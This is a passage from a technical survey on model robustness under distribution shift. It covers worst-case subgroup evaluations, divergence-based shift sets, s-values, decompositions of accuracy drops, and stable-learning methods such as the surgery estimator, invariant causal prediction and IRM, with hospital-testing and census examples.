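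$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx \mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ holds the slopes of the loss and $H$ its curvature. Both are averages over the original data, and no weights are necessary. For one yes-or-no variable and a single δ, they are

$$g=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,W\mid Z)],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell,(W-\mathbb{E}[W\mid Z])^2\mid Z\big)\big].$$

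In the example with four kinds of patient, the covariance of the loss with the test order is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.35 among the healthy and −0.6 × 0.4 × 0.50 among the sick. Weighted by group size, these almost cancel, so $g$ is only 0.0012. More testing adds about as much loss among the healthy as it removes among the sick. The curvature is 0.025. At δ = 1, the approximation gives a loss of 0.162, close to the exact 0.165. At δ = 5, it gives 0.466 while the exact loss is 0.344, because the parabola keeps rising after the testing rates have almost reached 100%.

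The last step is to maximize the quadratic approximation over all δ whose Euclidean length is at most some limit λ. Standard algorithms solve this quickly because it is a trust region problem, meaning a quadratic function with a single quadratic constraint. They work even though the function may curve upwards in some directions, which usually makes a maximum hard to find.

### Faces with shifted attributes

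Thams and colleagues tested the method on synthetic faces. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used it to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. They then fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet-50, to classify the gender of each face. Eight attributes could shift, and each had a separate δ for every combination of the attributes that influence it, which made 31 δ values in all. Since the generator can draw faces from any shifted distribution, they could compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy after that shift.

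They repeated the search on 100 validation sets, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximizing the reweighted loss directly. The original accuracy was 91.2%.

| Limit λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Its own estimate | Estimate by reweighting | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
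| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At λ = 2, the quadratic search found a more harmful shift than the direct search in 96% of the runs, and took 0.01 seconds on average compared with 2.14. The direct search greatly overestimated the harm of the shifts it found, probably because it selected values of δ where large weights happened to fall on misclassified faces. The most reliable procedure at every limit was to find the shift with the quadratic approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting.

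A typical shift at λ = 2 raised the proportion of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the proportion of young women who wear lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. So modest changes in several attributes can combine to reduce accuracy, and a developer can investigate the specific changes involved.

The experiment also shows that the method doesn't guarantee a bound. At λ = 10, the quadratic search found a shift with an accuracy of 64.8%, but the direct search found one with an accuracy of 59.6%, so the quadratic search had missed the worst case. Its own estimate of 46.6% happened to be low enough, but the method doesn't ensure that it will be.

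The size of the shift isn't easy to choose here either. If the whole shift of λ = 2 is in one attribute, its rate can go from 50% to 88%. If all 31 parameters change equally, each rate goes from 50% to only 59%. An expert can check the resulting testing rates when there are two parameters, but 31 are much harder to judge.

The parametric form also limits which shifts the bound covers. It rules out no shift in a yes-or-no variable, provided that each group has its own δ, but it can rule out realistic shifts in a continuous one. For example, if the evaluator lets the average age rise while the shape of the age distribution stays the same, the bound doesn't cover a hospital that opens a geriatric ward and gains a second peak of older patients. Large shifts in continuous variables also make reweighting erratic. In an example by Thams and colleagues, where the loss is itself a standard normal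 variable and its mean shifts by two standard deviations, the variance of the reweighted estimate is about 11 times that of the approximation.

### Other distances between distributions

The cap of 1/α on the weights is one of many ways to limit a shift. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio instead of restricting its maximum. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

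$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

A limit of log(1/α) on this average allows every shift that the cap allows, because a ratio that never exceeds 1/α can't have an average logarithm above log(1/α). It also allows larger shifts in small groups. With α = 0.5 and no invariant variables, the cap lets a group that makes up 8% of patients grow to at most 16%. The KL limit lets it grow to about 53%, since low ratios elsewhere can offset the high ratio for this group. Thams and colleagues call sets of shifts defined by a KL limit very conservative when the limit applies to the whole joint distribution. An evaluator worried that one small group will become much more common may still prefer a KL limit to a cap.

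All these sets only reweight cases already in the data, whereas sets based on optimal transport, such as Wasserstein sets, let the cases themselves move. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows both. Moving a case carries a penalty of θ₁ times the squared distance between its old and new features, and changing its weight carries a separate penalty that scales with θ₂. Setting θ₁ to infinity allows only reweighting, and setting θ₂ to infinity allows only movement.

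They illustrate the difference with 200 simulated points in two classes and a logistic regression whose cross-entropy loss has to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. With reweighting alone, a few points near the classifier's boundary get very large weights. With movement alone, many points have to move a long way. With both, the changes are moderate and spread over more of the data.

In the main version of transport sets, a case keeps its outcome when its features move. This changes the relationship between features and outcome, because a sick patient may now have a healthy patient's measurements. A transport set can therefore cover recording errors that no reweighting could reproduce, such as the failed database join in the music-streaming study. But once the features are scaled, squared distance penalizes moves equally in every direction, and real recording errors are rarely spread so evenly.

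The relative penalties for moving and reweighting data points can change which model is rated most stable. Blanchet and colleagues compared three neural networks that predict whether Californians in census data earn more than $50,000. The first was trained normally, the second was trained against altered inputs, and the third was trained with more emphasis on high-loss cases. The second was the most stable when the penalty for moving data points was low, and the third was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting them was low.

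They also moved one feature at a time to see which ones the model was sensitive to. The ordinary network and a logistic regression were both notably sensitive to the indicator for American Indian. This pointed to a real concern about race, since the network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% on the racial group where it did worst. But moving that indicator alone doesn't correspond to any change in the population. The data code most categories as separate indicators, so moving only one can create a person who belongs partly to a category, or to two mutually exclusive categories.

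### The smallest shift that does harm

Blanchet and colleagues fix an unacceptable loss, rather than the size of the shift, and look for the smallest shift that produces it. The robustness certificate does the same, measuring the shift by the size of the subgroup. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such stability measures as more intuitive than worst-case losses because nobody has to specify the size of the shift set in advance.

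An earlier measure of this type applies to statistical findings. *The s-value* (2021), by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, looks for the smallest KL divergence that changes the sign of an estimated parameter, such as the effect of a drug:

$$s=\exp\Big(-\inf_{Q:\ \operatorname{sign}\theta(Q)\ne\operatorname{sign}\theta(P)} D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big).$$

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the finding, and *The s-value* recommends treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. For a normally distributed quantity with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, $s = \exp(-m^2/2\sigma^2)$. If people's benefits from a drug average half a standard deviation above zero, $s$ is 0.88. It falls below 0.6 only if the average benefit exceeds about one standard deviation, which few treatments achieve. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) points out that if any shift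 is possible, a very small one can usually change the sign of a parameter. *The s-value* therefore includes a version in which only chosen variables shift and the distribution of everything else given those variables stays the same, much as in a worst-case subgroup search.

With a stability measure, someone still has to decide whether the smallest harmful shift could happen. In the example with four kinds of patient and a tolerable loss of 0.25, the certificate is 0.4. According to the table of reachable rates, this corresponds to a hospital that tests a quarter of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, which a reviewer could reasonably dismiss. But the loss is also 0.25 at a hospital that still tests 60% of its sick patients and now tests 46% of its healthy ones, as could happen under a screening programme. Covering this shift takes a share of about 0.22, so it is a much larger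 shift by the certificate's measure, although it is far more likely. An evaluator who considers only the smallest harmful shift would miss it. One remedy is to plot all the combinations of testing rates at which the loss exceeds the limit and ask whether any of them is realistic.

### A hospital that exceeds the bound

The parameter α sets how far $W$ may shift, but no value of α protects against a change in $P(V\mid W,Z)$, the distribution of the remaining variables given $W$ and $Z$.

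Suppose a second hospital has the same proportion of sick patients and the same testing rates as the first. The records don't show whether a patient has a chronic illness that distorts the vital signs. Among healthy untested patients, the model's loss is 0.01 for those without the chronic illness and 0.21 for those with it. At the first hospital, 20% of these patients have it, so their average loss is 0.05. At the second hospital, 70% have it, so the average is 0.15.

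| Group | Share of patients | Loss at the first hospital | Loss at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 72% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Healthy, tested | 8% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sick, untested | 8% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sick, tested | 12% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All patients | 100% | 0.148 | 0.220 |

The bound at α = 0.5 is 0.216, so the loss at the second hospital exceeds it even though test ordering did not change. The increase comes from the group on which the model did best, which is the group a worst-case search is least likely to select.

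A smaller share wouldn't reliably solve the problem. At α = 0.4 the bound is 0.25, which happens to be high enough for this hospital, but if the second hospital also tested 20% of the healthy and 20% of the sick, its loss would be 0.28. If the records included the illness, the evaluator could add it to $W$. A rise from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, so a search would then cover it at any share up to about 0.29.

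Write $\mu_Q$ for the conditional loss at the new hospital. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q-\mu]\ \le\ R_\alpha+\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q-\mu],$$

provided that the shift in $W$ stays within the limit. The last term is the average increase in loss among patients who look the same in $W$ and $Z$. In the table it is 0.072. The bound had only 0.068 to spare, the difference between 0.216 and 0.148, because test ordering hadn't changed. A violated assumption therefore doesn't always mean a violated bound. If the new hospital is far from the worst case in its test ordering, the bound can absorb a moderate change in the losses. An evaluator who can defend an upper limit on that change can also add it to the bound.

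### How often do outcomes change for the same features?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide the largest body of evidence in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They built a benchmark called WhyShift from five tabular data sets, three from the US census and two on traffic, and asked why models lose accuracy when applied to a different place or year. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different features and a part due to different outcomes for the same features.

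The split relies on a third distribution of features, $S$, with density proportional to $p\,q/(p+q)$. It is high only where both the old and the new population have many cases. The change in loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q-\mu_P]}_{\text{outcomes given features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]}_{\text{features}}.$$

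Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the expected losses given all the features in the old and new populations. The middle part compares the two populations at the same features, so it is zero if the invariance assumption of covariate shift holds. These are some of the results for boosted trees:

| Prediction task | Change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to outcomes given features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
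| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians (resampled) | 11.2 | 0% |

In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in outcomes for the same features accounted for over half of the drop. (The figure is 80% in the paper's introduction.) If an evaluator lets all the features of a tabular data set shift and assumes that the risk given those features stays the same, that assumption will usually fail in data like these when the model gets much worse.

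However, Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large drops, so the percentage doesn't measure how often such changes occur among all moves to a new place. None of the data came from hospitals. They also didn't calculate worst-case bounds, and a drop of 10 points may well be smaller than the worst case at a share of 0.2, even if it happens for a reason that the bound ignores.

WhyShift also defines a change in outcomes more broadly than a change in $P(V\mid W,Z)$. If a model's performance drops because doctors order tests more freely, WhyShift's method would attribute the drop to a change in outcomes given features, but a subgroup search with disease status in $Z$ can cover it. A well-chosen set of invariant variables might therefore let the search cover some of the 87.2%, though the published figures don't show how many.

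Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes, and one of their experiments supports this. When they added a census variable for English-speaking ability to the income model, the drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. An evaluator who had that variable could let it shift, but one without it would have seen no sign in the Californian data that it mattered.

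*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that people label images consistently from place to place, so mainly the mix of images changes. If so, the invariance assumption was more plausible in the satellite-image study than it is for hospital records. But this is a general argument about how labels arise, and the paper studies only tabular shifts, with 7,650 geographical shifts assembled from three census data sets.

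### Using labelled cases from the new site

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tries to identify which kind of change has occurred after a credit-scoring model's performance falls. It starts from a drop in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. It tests first whether a different mix of borrowers explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to a changed relationship between features and default. This remainder can also contain errors in the estimated weights, so a large remainder is better evidence of a changed relationship than a small one.

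The second method, from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, splits the change in loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q-\mu_P].$$

It then tests whether either part is concentrated in a subgroup and which variables could account for it. Subgroups matter because loss can rise for some patients and fall for others, and these changes can cancel in the average. Unlike the three-part split, this formula needs the conditional loss from the old population for every kind of case in the new one, including kinds that used to be rare.

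An evaluator can apply the same idea to the worst-case bound, with $W$ and $Z$ in place of all the features. The conditional loss $\hat\mu(W,Z)$ fitted at the first hospital predicts each patient's loss at the second. If invariance holds, the differences between actual and predicted losses average zero, apart from chance and errors in the fit. In the chronic-illness example, they average 0.072. If each loss is 0 or 1, the standard error of this average with 500 patients is about 0.017, so a few hundred patients with known outcomes would very probably be enough to detect the difference from zero.

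## How do stable-learning methods train on relationships that do not change?

The evaluations described so far test a model that has already been trained. Stable learning applies similar assumptions during training, so that the model relies only on relationships that should hold wherever people use it.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) uses a well-known failure to illustrate why models should train on relationships that do not change. Researchers trained a model on hospital patients with pneumonia to predict who would die, and the plan was to use it to decide whom to admit. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death because the hospital had been more likely to send them straight to intensive care, which the data didn't show. For people who haven't been admitted yet, that prediction is dangerously wrong. If the records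 had included intensive care, a model that accounted for it could have made predictions that don't depend on the admission policy.

To find such relationships, a developer needs a causal graph, data from several places, or a stronger assumption about a single data set.

### Training as if test orders were random

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* introduced the surgery estimator, which requires a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that may change. The estimator predicts the outcome as if someone had set the shifting variables by intervention. It is named for the corresponding change to the graph, which deletes the arrows into those variables.

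The robust model in the sepsis study was a surgery estimator. Subbaswamy and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression for the probability of a test order given disease status and demographics. They then trained a random forest on all the features, giving each patient a weight of

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{order}\mid\text{disease},\text{demographics})}.$$

In the earlier example with four kinds of patient, 20% are sick, and clinicians test 10% of the healthy and 60% of the sick. If we ignore demographics, the weights are as follows.

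| Group | Share of patients | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 72% | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 40% |
| Healthy, tested | 8% | 1/0.1 = 10 | 40% |
| Sick, untested | 8% | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 10% |
| Sick, tested | 12% | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 10% |

Before weighting, 60% of tested patients and 10% of untested patients are sick. After weighting, 20% of each group is sick, so whether a patient was tested no longer helps predict disease.

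The weights work because they cancel the one factor that differs between hospitals. With the test order as $W$, and disease status and demographics as $Z$,

$$\frac{P(V,W,Z)}{P(W\mid Z)}=P(V\mid W,Z)\,P(Z).$$

Two hospitals that differ only in their ordering policy therefore have the same weighted distribution, and with enough data they would train the same model. This again depends on $Z$ including the right variables, such as fever if clinicians order tests because of it.

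The model can still use the test's result. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. An ordinary model and a surgery estimator would then predict these risks of disease:

| Patient's record | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 20% |
| Positive result | 92% | 67% |
| Negative result | 25% | 5% |

The ordinary model gives a patient with a negative result a higher risk than a patient with no test. That is correct at this hospital because its clinicians test few healthy people, but it would make little sense at a hospital that tests everyone. The surgery estimator's 67% and 5% are the correct risks at that second hospital.

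Large weights make the training data less informative. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 41% of the actual number of patients, so training on 10,000 weighted patients is roughly like training on 4,100 unweighted ones. If clinicians tested only 1% of healthy patients, each of those tested would have a weight of 100. The sepsis study also reused settings tuned for the ordinary forest, which may have put the robust model at a disadvantage.

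### Unrecorded causes and the search for a usable formula

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* presents a harder case, in which a cause of the shifting variable is missing from the records. Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, and nobody records smoking.

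A model that uses aspirin to predict cancer picks up the prescribing policy, because aspirin is a sign of smoking. Leaving aspirin out and using only chest pain doesn't help, because the amount of pain depends on who takes aspirin. The surgery estimator instead uses

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{pain},do(\text{aspirin}))\ \propto\ P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain}\mid\text{cancer},\text{aspirin}),$$

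where *do* means that someone sets the value by intervention. Both factors on the right can be estimated from the records, and neither depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin.

With other hidden causes, such a formula may not exist. The surgery estimator uses the existing ID algorithm to determine whether the recorded data are enough to calculate a given interventional distribution. It tries every subset of the features that don't shift, keeps those for which a formula exists, and selects the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training hospital. The search finds a stable estimator of this kind if one exists.

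The estimator can even handle a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome, such as a change in how common the disease is. In the aspirin example, it would then drop $P(\text{cancer})$ and use only the second factor. No method that only selects features can stay stable under such a change.

### Learning what is stable from several hospitals

A developer who has no causal graph but has data from several hospitals can look for relationships that are the same in all of them. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, relies on the fact that an outcome's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other mechanisms change. For each subset of the features, the developer tests whether the outcome's distribution given that subset is the same in every hospital. The method returns the features that appear in every subset that passed.

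Suppose two hospitals have patients of different ages and different testing policies, but the same risk of disease at each age. Age alone passes the invariance test. The empty subset fails because disease is more common at the hospital with older patients, and any subset that includes the test order also fails. Age and fever together may also pass if fever is equally common among sick patients at both hospitals, and equally common among healthy ones. Age is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method returns it.

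Taking the intersection is cautious. If the data include all the direct causes, the set of those causes should be one of the subsets that pass. When it passes, the intersection can contain only direct causes. It may still omit some of them, and it usually leaves out useful symptoms such as fever.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues aim to predict well, so they look for any invariant subset of features, whether or not the features are causes. They could therefore use age and fever together. In one experiment, they predicted a target gene's activity after an intervention on another gene. The other gene remained a good predictor when it was a cause of the target, but the relationship could change dramatically when it was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it. In those cases, models based on invariant subsets made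 less severe mistakes than a model trained on the pooled data. Predicting the average activity, which uses no features, also did comparatively well.

Both methods search over subsets of the features, and ten features already have 1,024 subsets. A subset also passes when the sample is too small to detect a difference.

### Invariant risk minimization

For images, choosing a subset of the features makes little sense, because a single pixel has no stable meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to learn a representation instead. The model has two parts, a function $\Phi$ that turns the input into a representation and a classifier $w$ that makes predictions from it. With $R_e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, such as one hospital, the objective is

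$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the representation. A representation that contains only whether a test was ordered violates this constraint if 60% of tested patients are sick at one hospital and 20% at another, because the best classifier would differ between the hospitals.

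This constraint is hard to enforce directly, because checking it involves solving an optimization problem for each environment. The practical version fixes the classifier at $w=1$, so that $\Phi$ makes the predictions itself, and adds a penalty if rescaling them would reduce the loss in some environment:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

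Suppose the loss is squared error and a model predicts a risk of 60% for tested patients and 10% for untested ones. These predictions are correct at the hospital with the four kinds of patient, so the derivative there is zero. A second hospital has the same prevalence but tests 20% of both the sick and the healthy. The derivative there is 0.08, so the penalty is positive. A model that predicts 20% for everyone has a derivative of zero at both hospitals.

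But the practical penalty can miss a changed relationship. If the second hospital tests 25% of its sick patients and 6.25% of its healthy ones, 50% of its tested patients and 17% of its untested patients are sick. The model's predictions of 60% and 10% are wrong for both groups, yet the derivative is zero because the errors cancel.

Methods that compare environments also depend on which environments the developer has. If every training hospital has the same testing policy, the test order looks invariant, and none of these methods will exclude it. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) state this requirement as a formal assumption: every mechanism that may change after deployment must already differ between at least two of the training environments.

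### Removing correlations within one data set

With only one environment, there are no differences to compare. Kuang and colleagues proposed a method for this case in 2018 that reweights the data until the features are no longer related to one another. For yes-or-no features, the weights $w$ minimize

$$\sum_j\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_w[X_{-j}\mid X_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_w[X_{-j}\mid X_j=0]\,\Big\|^2,$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $X_j$, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is a weighted average. In other words, cases with and without each feature should have the same average values of all the other features. Later versions of this approach handle continuous features.

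Suppose patients fall into three equally common temperature bands, with disease risks of 10%, 10% and 40%. The shares that arrive by ambulance are 20%, 20% and 80%, but arriving by ambulance doesn't itself affect the risk. A linear model can't represent the sudden rise in the top band, so it partly compensates by adding 5.6 percentage points to the predicted risk of patients who arrived by ambulance. At a hospital where ambulance use is unrelated to temperature, this adjustment makes the predictions worse.

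To remove the correlation, the developer can weight ambulance patients by 2 in the lower two bands and 0.5 in the top band, and other patients by 0.75 in the lower two and 3 in the top. Ambulance arrival is then equally common in all three bands, and its coefficient falls to zero. The model still fits the temperature effect badly, but it no longer uses an irrelevant feature to compensate. The weights would be unnecessary for a model flexible enough to fit the three bands.

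This approach assumes that some features are stable and that, given those, the others carry no further information about the outcome. Test orders violate this assumption because disease affects them directly. If the order is the only feature, the method has no other feature to decorrelate it from, so the share of sick patients among the tested stays at 60%. The surgery estimator can remove this relationship because its weights depend on the outcome as well as the features, but it requires the causal graph to identify the relationship as one to remove.

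### Three levels of stability

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria compare many of these methods in one framework. They mark each arrow in the causal graph as stable or unstable, and show that a predictive distribution is stable if it uses no association that runs through an unstable arrow and if the outcome's mechanism doesn't change. The methods differ in how precisely they can remove the unstable arrows.

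| Level | Distribution | How it removes an unstable arrow | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $P(Y\mid X_S)$, for a subset of features | Leaves out or conditions on whole variables | Invariant causal prediction, invariant subsets, covariate balancing |
| 2 | $P(Y\mid do(W),X_S)$ | Deletes every arrow into $W$ | Surgery estimator |
| 3 | A distribution with counterfactual features | Can delete a single arrow | Counterfactual normalization |

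In the testing example, the arrow from disease to the test order is unstable. A level 1 method has to leave out the order, and it has to leave out the result too, since whether a patient has a result depends on the order. At level 2, the surgery estimator deletes only the arrows into the order and can still use the result. (The table omits IRM, which the framework doesn't classify. It seems closest to level 1, because it looks for a stable conditional distribution given a learned representation.)

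Level 3 comes from Subbaswamy and Saria's *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), which removes features with unstable paths to the outcome and can replace some of them with adjusted versions. For example, suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and hospitals differ in whom they give it to. A developer who knows this effect can add 10 points to treated patients' readings to estimate what their blood pressure would have been without the drug. The adjusted reading keeps the disease's effect on blood pressure and removes the part that depends on prescribing.

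Every stable distribution at one level can also be written as a distribution at the next, so a failed search at level 1 doesn't mean stable prediction is impossible. But higher levels require more knowledge. Level 1 distributions can always be estimated from the training data. Whether a level 2 distribution can be estimated depends on the graph, and level 3 also requires assumptions about the form of each effect, such as linearity.

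### What stability costs

A stable model gives up information that may be useful at the next hospital. Thams and colleagues point out that a model that ignores every test-related feature and uses only age has the same risk under any testing policy, but that such models can be "overly conservative" if the policy can change only so much. In the example with four kinds of patient, which has no ages, the equivalent model predicts 20% for everyone. These are the mean squared errors of the three models under different policies:

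| Healthy tested / sick tested | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator | Ignores the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 60% (training hospital) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| 20% / 20% | 0.163 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.153 | 0.126 | 0.160 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.137 | 0.091 | 0.160 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.160 |

The surgery estimator always makes the same prediction for a given record, but its error varies because some hospitals collect more informative records than others. It does worse than the ordinary model at the training hospital. If clinicians keep testing 60% of the sick, the ordinary model has the lowest error of the three models until they test about 29% of the healthy. The model that ignores the test beats the ordinary model only when clinicians test more than about 70% of the healthy.

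Worst-case subgroup evaluation can help a developer choose among these models based on how large a change the developer considers plausible. If test ordering may shift while disease status stays fixed, the ordinary model has the lowest worst-case loss for subgroup shares above about 0.66. Between 0.41 and 0.66, the surgery estimator is best. Below 0.41, the search can reach hospitals that test almost none of their sick patients, and the model that ignores the test is best.

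Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria found the same trade-off in a simulated linear system. They set the strength of an unstable relationship to 5 in training and drew its strength at future sites from a normal distribution around that value. When the standard deviation was below 3.1, the model that used the unstable relationship was closer on average to the best achievable error than the stable model was. But its highest error over the simulated sites was larger than the stable model's for every standard deviation they tried. They suggest starting from a stable model and adding unstable features back one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the average error over the sites the developer expects.

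They also used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme. They trained random forests to predict the number of rentals from the weather in one season and tested them on the other three. A search for invariant features had selected humidity and wind speed. The model with only those two features had a median squared error of 41 in the training season, compared with 37 for the model with all the weather features. In the other seasons, its average error was 58 compared with 51, but its errors varied over a range of 35 instead of 105. Its average error was higher even though the search for invariant features had used held-out data from all four seasons, including the three test seasons.

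*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* tests the surgery estimator on the same records, with one season held out at a time in each of two years. The estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. Its average error over all eight was 34.7, slightly higher than the 33.9 for ordinary linear regression. It also had the highest single error of any method, 54.8, in a season where ordinary regression had 47.7, so it didn't protect against the worst case as it was meant to. The researchers had to guess the causal graph, and they fitted each part of the estimator with a linear model. Either choice may have caused this.

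### Which stable features to use

The surgery estimator chooses among stable subsets by their loss at the training hospital. Liu, Zheng and colleagues object that the subset with the lowest loss there can be more vulnerable elsewhere. They prove that using all the stable features is optimal in the worst case if a condition on the causal graph holds. The condition concerns the shifting variables that the outcome affects directly. The outcome must have no direct arrow to anything that those variables affect in turn.

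Test ordering violates the condition, because disease affects the result directly as well as through the order. For a graph of this shape, the researchers prove that a model that uses the stable feature can have a higher worst-case error than one that ignores it. For example, in the last row of the table above, where a hospital tests all healthy patients and no sick ones, the surgery estimator has an error of 0.166, compared with 0.160 for the model that ignores the test.

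When the condition fails, the proposed method estimates the worst-case error of every candidate subset and chooses the subset with the lowest. The worst case covers any policy for the shifting variables, including a fixed rule that sets them from their causes. The researchers prove that some fixed rule always attains the worst case, as "test everyone who is healthy" does in the example, so they train a neural network to find the rule that maximizes a given subset's error. To save time, they group subsets that lead to the same predictions. Two subsets belong together if they share some features that make all their other features irrelevant to the outcome.

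They tested the method on people with and without Alzheimer's disease, using brain region volumes and genetic and demographic data to predict a score for how well each person manages everyday activities. They divided the data into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three, and repeated this three times. Grouping equivalent subsets cut the number of candidates from about 33.6 million to 25,307, and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

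| Method | Highest error over the test groups |
|---|---|
| Worst-case choice of subset | 0.890 |
| Surgery estimator | 1.069 |
| Invariant subsets | 1.165 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 |
| IRM | 1.223 |
| Ordinary training | 1.399 |

Every method designed for stability did better than ordinary training. The researchers also found that subsets with a lower validation loss tended to have a higher worst-case error, which supports their objection to choosing subsets by validation loss. But the age groups contained only 27 to 240 people and there were only three repetitions, so the order of the methods in the middle of the table is uncertain.

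The unlimited worst case again has the problem of including implausible hospitals. In the testing example, the method would ignore the test. This lowers the error from 0.166 to 0.160 at a hospital that tests exactly the wrong patients, but raises it from 0.116 to 0.160 at the training hospital. If the subgroup share is limited to 0.5, the surgery estimator has the lower worst-case error, 0.146. A developer who can rule out the most extreme policies should probably keep the test result.

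### Do invariant predictors transfer better?

The Alzheimer's study favours stable methods, but larger comparisons have often found little or no advantage over ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on images from four domains, including art, clip art and product pictures. IRM averaged 58.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training. Some other methods for new domains did slightly better than ordinary training, up to 62.5%. All the methods used default settings, and IRM's penalty weight λ may need more careful tuning.

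For tabular data, *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks in which ordinary boosted trees and neural networks consistently match or outperform IRM and similar methods. This may be because most features in such data are causes of the outcome. If all the features are causes and no important cause is missing, the conditional distribution that an ordinary model learns is already stable, so a stability method has little to remove. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated data with 50 features and varied how many were causes of the outcome and how many were effects. Ordinary methods performed well even when many features were effects, so the explanation is at best incomplete. No method was best in every setting.

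Missing causes are a problem for both kinds of model and may explain most of the large drops in accuracy in the WhyShift data. Invariant causal prediction can't correct for them because it assumes that the outcome's distribution given its recorded causes stays the same. But with data from enough places, its tests may reject every subset of variables, which would reveal the problem.

Restricting a model to causal variables also reduces its accuracy, according to work by Hardt and Kim. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which proposes a method for finding invariant causal features, describes its results as consistent with that earlier finding.

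*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) also found that excluding non-causal variables can worsen predictions on data that differ from the training data. Its model, cDEEP, uses only variables identified as causes of the outcome. The researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. In another test, they divided patients by whether they were admitted before or after 2014. The causal model predicted well for the older patients, but a version that also used the non-causal variables did better and beat the other methods in most cases.

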